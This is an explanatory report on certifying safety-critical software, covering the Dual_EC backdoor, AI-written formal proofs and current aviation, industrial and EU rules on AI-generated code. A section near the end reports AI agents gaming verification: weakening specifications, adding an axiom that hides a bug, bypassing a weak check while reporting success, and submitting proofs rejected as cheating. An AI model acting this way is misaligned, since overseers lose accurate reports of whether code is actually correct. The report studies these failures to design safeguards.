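Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker can't predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working back from the result to the number is practically impossible.

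The generator starts with a secret number s. It calculates the point sQ and releases most of that point's x-coordinate as output. It then calculates sP, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ. They can recover sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. Then they calculate

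e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

This gives them the next secret number, and from it they can predict everything the generator produces afterwards.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this possibility publicly in 2007, but NIST left Dual_EC in the standard. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm a deliberate weakness. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC and removed it from the standard in 2015. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knows e, so the back door is very likely but not proved.

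Certification made the back door in Dual_EC harder to avoid. The standard let users generate their own points, but a product that needed a FIPS 140 certificate had to use the published ones. A vendor that generated its own points for safety could therefore lose its certificate for Dual_EC. An OpenSSL version also passed validation despite a bug that stopped the generator from working at all, which became known only in late 2013. Even a valid proof that a program implemented Dual_EC correctly would have left the back door in place.

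The weakness may also have helped other attackers. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised changes in its firewall software. Researchers showed that somebody had replaced the point Q, which would have let whoever chose the new point decrypt customers' traffic.

### Evaluators who rarely pay for saying no

The Orange Book's evaluators had no financial reason to please vendors, but they kept adding requirements through their rulings. An evaluator who approves a flawed product may be blamed when someone breaks into it, but is rarely blamed for asking for another document, because the delay falls on the vendor and its customers.

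Attempts to correct this can go too far. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems in certification, including inconsistent interpretations of its regulations. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee co-chaired the resulting committee, and the FAA responded to its recommendations partly by expanding delegation. In 2015 government auditors found that the FAA's oversight of delegated companies often caught minor problems such as paperwork errors rather than risks to critical systems.

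### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The strongest evidence for any safeguard comes from the Gujarat experiment, which supports assigning examiners at random, paying them from a common fund and rechecking some of their work. A certification scheme could do the same with laboratories if enough of them had the right expertise.

Publishing the evidence also helps, but someone must be required to answer criticism. Outsiders found the weakness in Dual_EC within about a year of its publication, but the method stayed in the standard for another eight years.

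The MAX is a good argument for keeping new and critical functions under the regulator's direct control, and for reopening a decision when the design changes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas and earlier notice of changes. Its recommendations rest on its members' judgment of what these measures would have changed, since nobody can rerun the certification. The case for protecting representatives from their employers is similar. The pressure on them is well documented, but the 2024 panel's findings suggest that the new law hadn't removed it.

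Proof checkers offer a safeguard most earlier regimes lacked. If a vendor supplies a complete proof, anyone with access to it can rerun the checker, so it matters much less who paid the first examiner. But a proof checker would not have flagged MCAS's single sensor or the published points in Dual_EC, so a regulator with only a few independent experts should probably assign them to the specification.

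## Can AI now write the proofs, and do they prove the right thing?

AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs that would once have taken specialists years. In 2026, two researchers used AI to verify an existing operating-system kernel in 102 days. It is less certain that these proofs establish what users need. In one set of experiments, 11% to 15% of the AI-written programs that passed verification still failed hidden tests.

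### Draft, check, repair

Suppose a water plant needs a function that finds the highest of several pressure readings. The AI system first turns this request into a specification: the result must be one of the readings, and no reading may be higher. It then drafts a program:

```
function highest(readings):
    best = 0
    for each r in readings:
        if r > best:   best = r
    return best
```

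The checker rejects this draft because it can't prove that the result is one of the readings. If the readings are −5 and −3, for example, the function returns 0. The AI system uses the error message to repair the program by setting `best` to the first reading at the start. It also adds a condition that the list must not be empty.

The checker rejects the second draft too, although the program is now right. To reason about a loop that can run any number of times, the checker needs a fact that stays true each time the loop repeats. The AI system supplies the fact that `best` is the highest reading seen so far. When the loop ends, this covers the whole list, and the checker accepts the proof.

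Verifying a large program can require thousands of such intermediate facts, which people like LOCK's mathematicians used to find. Ordinary coding tools can now do much of this work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving whole lemmas to Claude Code, a general programming agent, which wrote complete proofs without human help. Claude Code did better than systems that follow a fixed, human-designed procedure for finding proofs.

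### What a proof checker leaves to trust

A checker tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. The checker must still be correct, and *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* recommends cross-checking with independent versions of Lean's checker written in different programming languages. Many AI studies use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny requires more trust because it relies on Z3, a complex automatic solver.

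Even a perfect checker confirms only that the theorem follows from its assumptions. If an author adds a false assumption as an axiom, the checker will accept whatever follows from it. Lean also lets authors fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder called `sorry`. A reviewer therefore needs a list of the axioms and placeholders a proof depends on, which software can produce. Someone also has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, and check that the program in the theorem is the one that will run.

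### Two enormous proofs in mathematics

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. One researcher occasionally told them which parts to work on next. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and they succeeded once they shared a map of the theorems still to be proved.

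The agents produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists its newer models at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the output alone would cost $240,000. The newer models are also faster, and the company reports that they formalized the proof in 30 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof.

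The company Axiom Math took on a longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many small errors in the published articles, along with 34 larger problems that had to be resolved.

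Length alone no longer puts a proof out of reach. A program confirmed that the agents had proved the version of Fermat's theorem already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains no placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. But the theorem has a one-line statement that mathematicians agreed on long ago, and the agents had Wiles's argument to follow. The engineers of a new pump controller have no agreed statement of everything it must do and no earlier proof to translate.

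### Verified code on benchmarks

AI models did poorly at writing verified software until recently. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite the CLEVER benchmark, on which models solved about 1 of 161 small verified-programming problems from start to finish. They also cite a 2025 study in which the success rate fell by 92% when a proof had to connect several functions.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) is a harder benchmark. It has 43 software projects adapted from real ones, with 2,705 specifications that people had reviewed. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the program in Lean and prove that it met every specification.

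| Agent's model | Projects completed, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, default setting | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications. Those it missed often depended on a fact about the whole project that it never found, and the code for any one of them could contain a bug. In five cases, agents chose a simpler and slower algorithm than the original because it was easier to verify. The specifications allowed this because they didn't require speed, but the slowdown could matter in a controller that has to respond within milliseconds.

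These models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, so their scores probably understate what AI systems could do by late 2026. But the programs are small. The best agent's median solution had 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof. The benchmark also largely leaves out concurrent programs, in which several activities run at once and can interfere with each other.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the AI system also has to write the specification. The paper's own system, VCG, succeeded from start to finish in only 7.8% of its attempts at 687 programming problems in Rust, compared with 5.5% for the best earlier published result. VCG used Claude Opus 4.7 and the problems differ from Vero's, so the need to write specifications may not explain all of the gap between the VCG and Vero results.

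### An existing kernel, written in C

Code that wasn't designed for proof is usually harder to verify, as the inspectors at Darlington and Sizewell B found. The most impressive AI result on such code is for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used in teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude to verify xv6 with Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They made few changes to xv6 apart from fixing bugs.

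| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of kernel | About 8,700 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Size of proof | About 200,000 lines at first | About 1.6 million lines |
| Formal work | 11 person-years, or 20.5 with new tools | Two researchers over 102 days, including new tools |
| What the proof covers | C code, and later the machine code | Machine code, including start-up code |
| What it leaves out | Start-up code, caches, timing channels | Whether programs keep making progress, leaks of data between programs |

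Even if both researchers had worked eight hours a day on all 102 days, they would have spent about a quarter of an hour per line of xv6, compared with 4.2 hours per line for seL4, including its tools. AI probably accounts for much of the difference, since the agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of the proof. It doesn't account for all of it, because the proofs establish different things and the xv6 project could use a ready-made mathematical model of the processor.

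The researchers still had plenty to do. They typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. In many they just told an agent to finish a particular proof, but in the longer ones they decided how to describe some part of the kernel. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. The researchers then discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal, which in three cases took three attempts. A company without people who could do this would probably have got stuck.

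Kaashoek and Zeldovich put the cost at under $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented computers. This leaves out their own time, and the flat subscription rate understates the cost of the computing. At Fable 5.2's list price, the output and the 2.5 billion tokens of new input (input that couldn't be reused from earlier requests) would cost about $29,000. That figure overstates the cost of the work done by cheaper models, but it also excludes a much larger volume of reused input.

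The work uncovered 10 bugs in the kernel and one in a program supplied with it. Some could crash the kernel, and another could make a program run leftover instructions from an earlier one. The agents kept the proof up to date through 26 revisions of the source code. The median revision took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the slowest took about 12 hours. Some changes to seL4 had required more than a person-year of proof repair. The xv6 results make proof look practical for software that changes every week in small ways. They don't show that agents could quickly repair a proof after a major redesign, because most of the revisions only moved code around in memory.

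A reviewer doesn't have to read the 1.6 million lines, because Rocq checks them. The main theorem describes what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. To understand it fully, a reviewer would have to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line model of the processor. The theorem would also hold for a system that never prints anything, so the researchers ran xv6 and saw that it did produce output.

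The hardware description was another source of error. The proof work exposed a bug in the standard processor model, and 77 tests against other implementations found 35 discrepancies with the researchers' model of the whole machine. For instance, the model assumed that a disk carries out requests in the order it receives them, which isn't always true.

### FORGE: Java for robot controllers

An operating system for teaching is a long way from the software that runs a plant. FORGE, a system that Wei and colleagues presented in June 2026, comes closer because it produces control software. Companies that make safety-critical products rarely use Lean or Dafny. FORGE therefore has the AI write ordinary Java and produces the formal descriptions separately, in steps:

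1. People write a numbered list of requirements, from which Claude Opus 4.8 writes a Java program, starting with the overall structure.
2. Simple checks confirm that the program compiles, that every requirement has some corresponding code, and that the code uses only permitted forms of Java.
3. A translator extracts a state machine, which consists of the controller's operating modes and the conditions for moving between them.
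4. Other translators describe the controller in the languages of three verifiers.
5. If a verifier reports a failure, FORGE turns it into an instruction that points to the relevant Java code. Claude edits the program, and the process repeats.

An extra audit rejects results that pass the verifier only because there was nothing to prove, such as when the property to be preserved is simply "True".

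Wei and colleagues use three verifiers because each finds faults that the others miss.

| Verifier | What it examines | A fault that it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Each change of mode separately | A change that breaks its own stated conditions |
| FDR4 | The possible sequences of events | A mode in which the controller accepts no event and gets stuck |
| Isabelle | The rules for changing modes, taken together | A mode that no rule covers |

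The tests of FORGE used three controllers whose designs came from earlier publications. One steers a small robot around obstacles (23 requirements, 221 lines of Java). Another can override the operator of an underwater vehicle to avoid a collision (51 requirements, 613 lines). The last guides a robot that searches for the source of a gas leak (81 requirements, 618 lines). FORGE ran five times on each, and all 15 runs passed the three verifiers within two or three rounds. The checks took about 2 to 15 minutes per run, not counting the time Claude spent writing.

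None of the 30 first drafts passed without feedback. In 15 runs, the team withheld the verifiers' results, so Claude could fix only the problems that the compiler and translators reported. All 15 ended with code that failed at least one verifier.

These comparisons show that Claude needed the feedback to satisfy the verifiers, but they are weaker evidence that the feedback made the controllers safer. All ten first drafts for the obstacle-avoiding robot failed at least partly because a name in the code clashed with a reserved word, and all ten for the gas-seeking robot failed to compile. Isabelle also rejected a version of the gas-seeking robot because no rule covered its final mode. Claude had to add a rule that does nothing, although the Java program would have been harmless without it.

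A more serious weakness is that FORGE generates its specifications, the Dafny conditions, from the Java program. If Claude wrote the wrong safe distance into the collision-avoidance code, the same wrong distance would probably appear in the condition, and the proof would succeed. The analysts at Sizewell B ran the same risk when they derived specifications from finished code. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their check against the requirements finds missing code but not incorrect code.

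No one has proved that FORGE's translators preserve the meaning of the Java. The method can't yet handle models that combine software with continuous physical change, such as rising pressure in a pipe. Wei and colleagues tested only one AI model, and only on the type of controller their translators were built for. They describe the results as evidence for an engineer to review, and as a step towards certification.

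Neither project therefore covers the usual case in a power station or water plant, where a large, old C program controls physical equipment. The proof of xv6 suggests that agents can handle existing C, and FORGE suggests that they can satisfy verifiers on small controllers, but somebody would still have to work out what the old program is supposed to do.

### A sorted list with nothing in it

A control room might list its alarms by urgency, with 1 as the most urgent. Suppose the specification requires only that the numbers in the output never decrease. This program satisfies it:

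```
function sort(alarms):
    return []
```

An empty list contains no number that is out of order, so the proof succeeds, and the operators never see an alarm.

The specification could also require that every number in the input appear in the output, and vice versa. This rules out the empty list, but if the input is 3, 1, 3, the program can still return 1, 3 and drop one of the alarms. To prevent this, the specification has to require that each number appear as many times in the output as in the input. The only acceptable output is then 1, 3, 3, though the specification still doesn't limit how long the program takes to produce it.

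Requirements of this kind are also among the hardest to prove. On Vero, specifications that require an output to account for all the relevant inputs had the highest failure rate, 47%. An AI system that chooses its own specification could avoid the hardest part of the work by leaving out such requirements.

Even a useful theorem can be incomplete in this way. The zlib proof that De Moura cites shows that, for files smaller than about one gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that stored every file without shrinking it would also satisfy that theorem. The proof also concerns a new version in Lean, so it guarantees nothing about the C library people already use.

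### How often are AI-written specifications wrong?

Studies don't give a single error rate because they use different models and count different things. The most striking figures come from Vempaty and colleagues, who rebuilt an existing system for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7, and tested it on HumanEval, a set of small Python tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no stated condition on their output, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification.

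These figures are weak evidence of how well Claude writes specifications, because the example in the system's prompt contained no such condition and Claude followed it. The figures do show that a "verified" rate can mislead. A buyer who saw only the 99.1% might think nearly all the programs had been proved to give the right answers.

VCG, the team's own system, rejects programs whose conditions don't refer to the specification. Even so, hidden tests exposed wrong behaviour in 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another. Weak or wrong specifications are the most likely cause, though faulty tests or translation errors could explain some of the failures.

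Faulty code can also mislead an AI system that writes a specification for it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this on C code. In one condition, the small model GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 specifications that approved an incorrect program because the program had misled the model, and another 12 that did so because they were too weak. In a second condition, the counts were 21 and 13. Such approvals were much less common than rejections, but only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a valid specification that matched the requirement.

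*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, the language used for SHOLIS. One component, for encryption designed to resist quantum computers, was correct for only one of its settings. Another passed every proof even though it mixed up the order of data when deriving a key. In each case the proof was valid, but nobody had specified the property that mattered. The developers could find such defects only through standard test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications.

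### Testing the specification

An automatic check can at least detect a missing specification. Vempaty and colleagues' check looks for a condition that refers to the intended specification, and takes less than a hundredth of a second per component. But it would accept a condition that refers to a specification that is always true, and it can reject a good condition written elsewhere.

Testing the specification on examples reveals more. For the alarm list, a tester would pair the input 3, 1, 3 with the right answer, 1, 3, 3, and with wrong answers, such as the empty list. A specification that accepts a wrong answer is too weak, and one that rejects the right answer is mistaken or too strict. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) applied such tests to 110 programs. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote incorrect conditions that Dafny could still prove,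 and the tests reliably exposed them.

In mutation testing, testers instead make small changes to the program that alter its behaviour, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and see whether the specification rules out the altered versions. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) used this method on conditions that AI models had inserted into correct programs. An older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.89 out of 1 for writing conditions that would run, but only 0.26 for rejecting faulty versions. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores input conditions and output conditions separately, since a specification can be sound for one and weak for the other. It also warns that existing methods don't check whether the AI quietly changed the program to fit its specification.

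Contradictory specifications need another kind of test, so Vero lets agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a given specification. While Ye and colleagues were preparing the benchmark, this and related checks exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

A simple program can sometimes replace a specification. De Moura suggests that people and AI write a slow version that is obviously correct, and that the AI then writes a fast one and proves that both always give the same results. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that do this with existing programs. The approach suits old control software whose documents are lost, because the new version can't behave differently from the old one, though this means it also keeps the old one's mistakes.

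All these methods depend on someone knowing some right or wrong answers. If nobody realises that the pipe can take only 60, no test of the specification will reveal that the limit of 80 is dangerous.

### Why the programmer shouldn't write the specification

An AI agent told to complete a proof can do so by changing what it has to prove. Early in the project to verify xv6, when a function's specification and proof were in the same file, agents often weakened the specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until the specification was meaningless. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced the problem by putting the two in separate files and telling agents which files they could change. In another case, an agent that couldn't prove a function correct changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, hiding a bug it hadn't noticed.

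A worse problem was that the researchers' theorem about recovery from a power failure assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about saved files. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it. They found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes a similar case with the security software in SPARK, where an agent got round a weak check and reported success. If the same agents write the specification, the program and the proof, they could weaken the specification and every proof would still succeed. It therefore seems safer to prevent agents from editing the specification than to rely on catching them afterwards.

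Before grading an agent's work, Vero copies only the permitted parts into a fresh version of the project. The grader also rejects unapproved axioms. Even so, for 14% of the specifications that the best agent failed to prove, it had submitted a proof that the grader rejected as cheating.

The tests on faulty C code also suggest that whoever writes the specification should work from the requirements without seeing the program, or they may copy its mistakes. A second AI system could do this, but two copies of the same model may misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way. An engineer who knows the plant is a better safeguard if the specification is short enough to read. The definitions behind the xv6 theorem run to 4,600 lines, even without the processor model, and would take a careful reader days.

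## How do current standards and laws treat code written by AI?

None of the main safety and security rules in Europe and the United States requires developers to prove AI-written code correct, and none sets a different standard for code because an AI system wrote it. The rules mostly concern how developers plan, review and test software. The use of AI matters under these rules when a developer wants to rely on its work without checking it.

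### AI in the aircraft and AI that writes its software

Most aviation documents about AI cover machine learning that runs inside the aircraft, such as a neural network that looks for other traffic in camera images. Engineers train such a network on data instead of writing it from requirements, which makes much of the usual certification evidence uninformative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage while providing almost no evidence that the network works correctly.

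An engineer can trace each of the three branches in an AI-written clamp function to a requirement and test it as if a person had written it.

| Document | Status | AI that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Published in July 2024 | Mainly trained models in aircraft, with AI tools as a research topic |
| EASA's first proposed rules (NPA 2025-07) | Published in November 2025, with a second proposal due in 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised machine learning |
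| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026 for comment | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, with publication planned for the end of 2026 | Supervised models that don't change in service, up to Level C |

EASA's first proposal sets out a general framework, and its second is meant to apply that framework to each area of aviation (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). EASA has left generative AI, the kind that writes code, for a later extension (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). EASA (2026) took comments on the concept paper until 12 August.

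The FAA is developing general rules from individual projects. The first projects include a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose a Level D function so that they could work out what evidence to require without much risk.

ARP6983 comes from a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE formed in 2019. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), show that conventional software stays under DO-178C. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the new date as the end of 2026.

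The Level C limit applies to trained models. It doesn't stop an AI system from writing ordinary Level A source code, which developers would then have to verify under DO-178C.

### When a tool needs qualification

Nobody has to certify that a human programmer writes correct flight software, because reviews and tests are designed to catch the programmer's mistakes. DO-178C treats tools similarly. Developers must qualify a tool only if they use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step and don't verify its output. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it can be trusted for that use. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, specifies what the evidence must contain.

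There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the most demanding. According to EASA guidance, a tool's level depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the level of the software.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also use its result to justify dropping another step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
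| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose an AI system writes the code for the spoiler rule at Level A. If engineers review the code against its requirements, run the required tests and measure coverage as usual, they don't need to qualify the AI system, because they have checked everything it produced. If they skipped those checks, they would have to qualify it to TQL-1, which takes about as much evidence as Level A software.

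An AI system that reviews human-written code needs TQL-5 if nobody repeats its review, because it could let an error through. It needs TQL-4 if the engineers also use its review to justify dropping some of the tests. An AI system can therefore write Level A code without qualification but needs qualification even if it only takes over a check.

A proof checker fits these rules much better than a language model. An AI system could write both a program and its proof, and the developers could qualify only the checker. This approach follows from the rules but isn't established practice. Engineers would still have to review the specification and meet the other conditions in DO-333, such as showing that the requirements are complete.

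### Why a language model is hard to qualify

*AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) gives reasons why AI tools are a poor fit for qualification. Their output is probabilistic, while qualification is designed for predictable tools. Users may not know how the developer trained the AI system, how many errors it misses or why it reached a particular answer. Charrier, who works for the embedded-software company Wind River, concludes that a person has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

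Secret training data is a smaller obstacle at TQL-5, because developers don't need evidence of how the tool was built. They still have to state what the tool must do and show that it does it. An AI code reviewer, for example, might be required to report every mismatch between a program and its English requirements. No set of tests comes close to covering every possible pairing of program and requirements. Developers could make the reviewer's answers repeatable by freezing the model and removing the randomness from its choice of words, but a small change in the wording of a requirement might still change the verdict.

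According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), developers can reuse a tool's qualification without further work only if its version, operational requirements and environment all stay the same. After a change, they must work out which parts of the evidence still hold. AI companies release new models every few months, and a customer who uses one over the internet may not control when it changes.

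Complying with safety standards is also a challenge for ordinary verification tools. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, list it among the open challenges for their own verifier, which dates from 2009.

Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs" and recommends recording every item that AI produces and whether someone has reviewed it. Seres's company sells software for this purpose, but his example shows why reviews matter. In it, an engineer has an AI system write a test for a function that converts a sensor reading to a temperature. The test gets the expected answer by calling the same function, so it compares the function with itself and can never fail.

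A test like this for the clamp function would pass even if the limit were wrongly set at 100. A set of such tests could also satisfy MC/DC, because coverage depends on which inputs the tests run, not on whether the expected results are right. DO-178C also requires developers to review the tests, so a person should catch the problem, but only by reading each test closely.

### What aviation regulators have said about AI-written code

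EASA (2026) made the clearest statement in a paper it presented to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. It said that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", while a tool whose output a company relies on without such verification should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This applies the logic of DO-330 to AI, but it is one paragraph of a discussion paper and doesn't bind anyone. EASA's separate work on trustworthy AI tools falls in the agency's 2024–2027 phase, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

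The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". The FAA acknowledges that its existing rules were written without AI in mind, but considers them general enough to apply. It says language models might eventually develop software, test it and trace requirements more reliably than people do, but can also invent material, and it calls research on this a high priority.

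The FAA thinks a single AI system might eventually read all the documents about an aircraft and point out gaps. Such a system could have helped with the 737 MAX, where the description of MCAS was scattered over several documents, but only if Boeing had put the missing facts in at least one of them.

The FAA came closest to requiring companies to disclose AI-written material. Its roadmap lists a planned policy statement, with a draft scheduled for the end of 2024. Under it, applicants who use AI in their systems or to develop documents should tell the FAA early and discuss how to certify the result. This would help the FAA decide what to examine, but wouldn't by itself raise the standard of evidence.

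Neither agency has settled what counts as an independent check of AI-written code. Where DO-178C requires independence, it allows a tool to do the checking instead of a second person. The standard doesn't address cases where one copy of a model writes the code and another copy, prone to the same misreadings, writes the tests.

The regulators also haven't said how much AI-written code one person can responsibly review. EASA warns in its advice on AI systems generally that putting a human in the loop isn't enough by itself. The same concern applies to an engineer who approves thousands of lines a day.

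### Factories and cars

IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, sorts development tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the running program. A T2 tool, such as a test program, can miss an error but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that ends up in the program, so an AI code generator would probably be T3. For T3, developers need evidence that the tool works as documented. Without it, they must have effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults could cause. For the valve controller, one such measure might be a mechanical relief valve.

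IEC 61508 also comes closer than the other standards to requiring proof. It recommends formal methods for the most critical software, and a developer who omits them is expected to explain why and get the assessor's agreement. In practice, a developer can justify the omission by using other techniques, and few industrial systems need the top safety level.

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, recommends formal verification of individual software units at its two highest levels, but less strongly than inspection or static analysis. Whether developers must qualify a tool depends on whether a fault in it could introduce a safety-related error or leave one undetected, and on how likely somebody is to prevent or notice the mistake. If detection is very likely, they don't need to qualify the tool. Developers could therefore use an AI system without qualifying it if they thoroughly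 review and test the code it writes, as they could in aviation.

When ISO 26262 does require a tool to be qualified, developers can sometimes cite its record in earlier projects. That record counts only for the version they used, so frequent model updates would undermine this evidence too.

Committees have been working on third editions of both standards. Most newer documents on AI concern AI inside the product, such as ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles. The draft of ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, is more relevant to AI-written code because, according to ELISA, it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. If the final version keeps that appendix, industrial developers may have specific guidance on AI code generators before aviation developers do.

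Aviation authorities may also come to accept standards from other industries. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force “Abstraction Layer” Report #3* (2024) describes 20 criteria, drawn from DO-178C and related guidance, for judging alternatives. The task force chose ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard, for a trial. It intended the criteria for a working group to use in assessing public standards and methods, not for one company's application. A published method for verifying AI-written code could go through the same process, but a manufacturer couldn't use the process to get a private method approved.

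### Reactors and power grids

Nuclear regulators still make many of these decisions reactor by reactor, as they did at Darlington and Sizewell B. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed IEEE 7-4.3.2, a standard for computers in reactor safety systems. The standard lets developers either validate a software tool or use it so that later checks will catch defects it misses. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects evidence of a sound development process and, separately, an independent examination of the finished software. Evidence of a sound process would be harder to provide for AI-written code, because nobody can fully explain how the model arrived at the program. The independent examination would be much the same as for human-written code.

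Neither country has a general rule requiring a formal proof for reactor software, but a regulator can demand one for a particular system if the other evidence doesn't convince it.

The mandatory standards for the North American power grid, known as NERC CIP, bind the companies that run the grid, not the firms that write its software. Utilities must manage the risks from their suppliers and control changes to important systems. Before they install new software on the more important ones, they must verify that it came from the expected supplier and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier offers a way to check. A utility could therefore confirm that a relay's software is the genuine product of a known manufacturer without learning that an AI system wrote all of it.

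### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It exempts some products that have their own rules, including medical devices, certified aviation equipment and most vehicles. Manufacturers must assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

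The product's class determines who checks that it complies.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most products, including typical industrial controllers | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, routers, password managers | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised European standards or an accepted equivalent; otherwise an outside body |
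| Important, class II | Firewalls, hypervisors | An outside body, or a European certification scheme |
| Critical | Smart cards, smart meter gateways | As for class II, unless the European Commission makes a certificate compulsory |

Makers of free and open-source products in the two "important" classes may assess themselves if they publish their technical documentation. Under one option for outside assessment, the outside body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system instead of examining the product itself, and the manufacturer checks its own products.

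The water-plant controller would normally be in the default class. The Commission's 2022 proposal had put industrial control systems on the "important" list, and in the higher class if they were intended for essential services such as water and energy suppliers, but the final law took these systems off the list. A controller also doesn't move up a class just because it contains an operating system. Its manufacturer could therefore have an AI system write the software, assess the result itself and sell it to a waterworks without outside examination.

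Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, even for products they sold before that date. The main requirements take effect on 11 December 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody has to show that a new product meets the Act's security requirements.

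The Act doesn't require formal proof for any class of product. Manufacturers must list a product's main software components, but an AI-written function in the manufacturer's own code wouldn't appear as a separate item. The Act also deals only with security, and a clamp function with the wrong limit could burst the pipe without giving an attacker a way in.

The EUCC, the European version of Common Criteria, is the obvious scheme for certifying smart cards. *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), shows how it works for an Infineon smart-card chip. Infineon applied, the commercial laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated the chip, and the BSI issued the certificate on 27 April 2026. The certificate is at the scheme's "high" level, where national authorities normally issue certificates. The laboratory evaluated the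 chip as a whole at EAL5 with additions, and some of its security functions at EAL6, with the strictest kind of vulnerability analysis.

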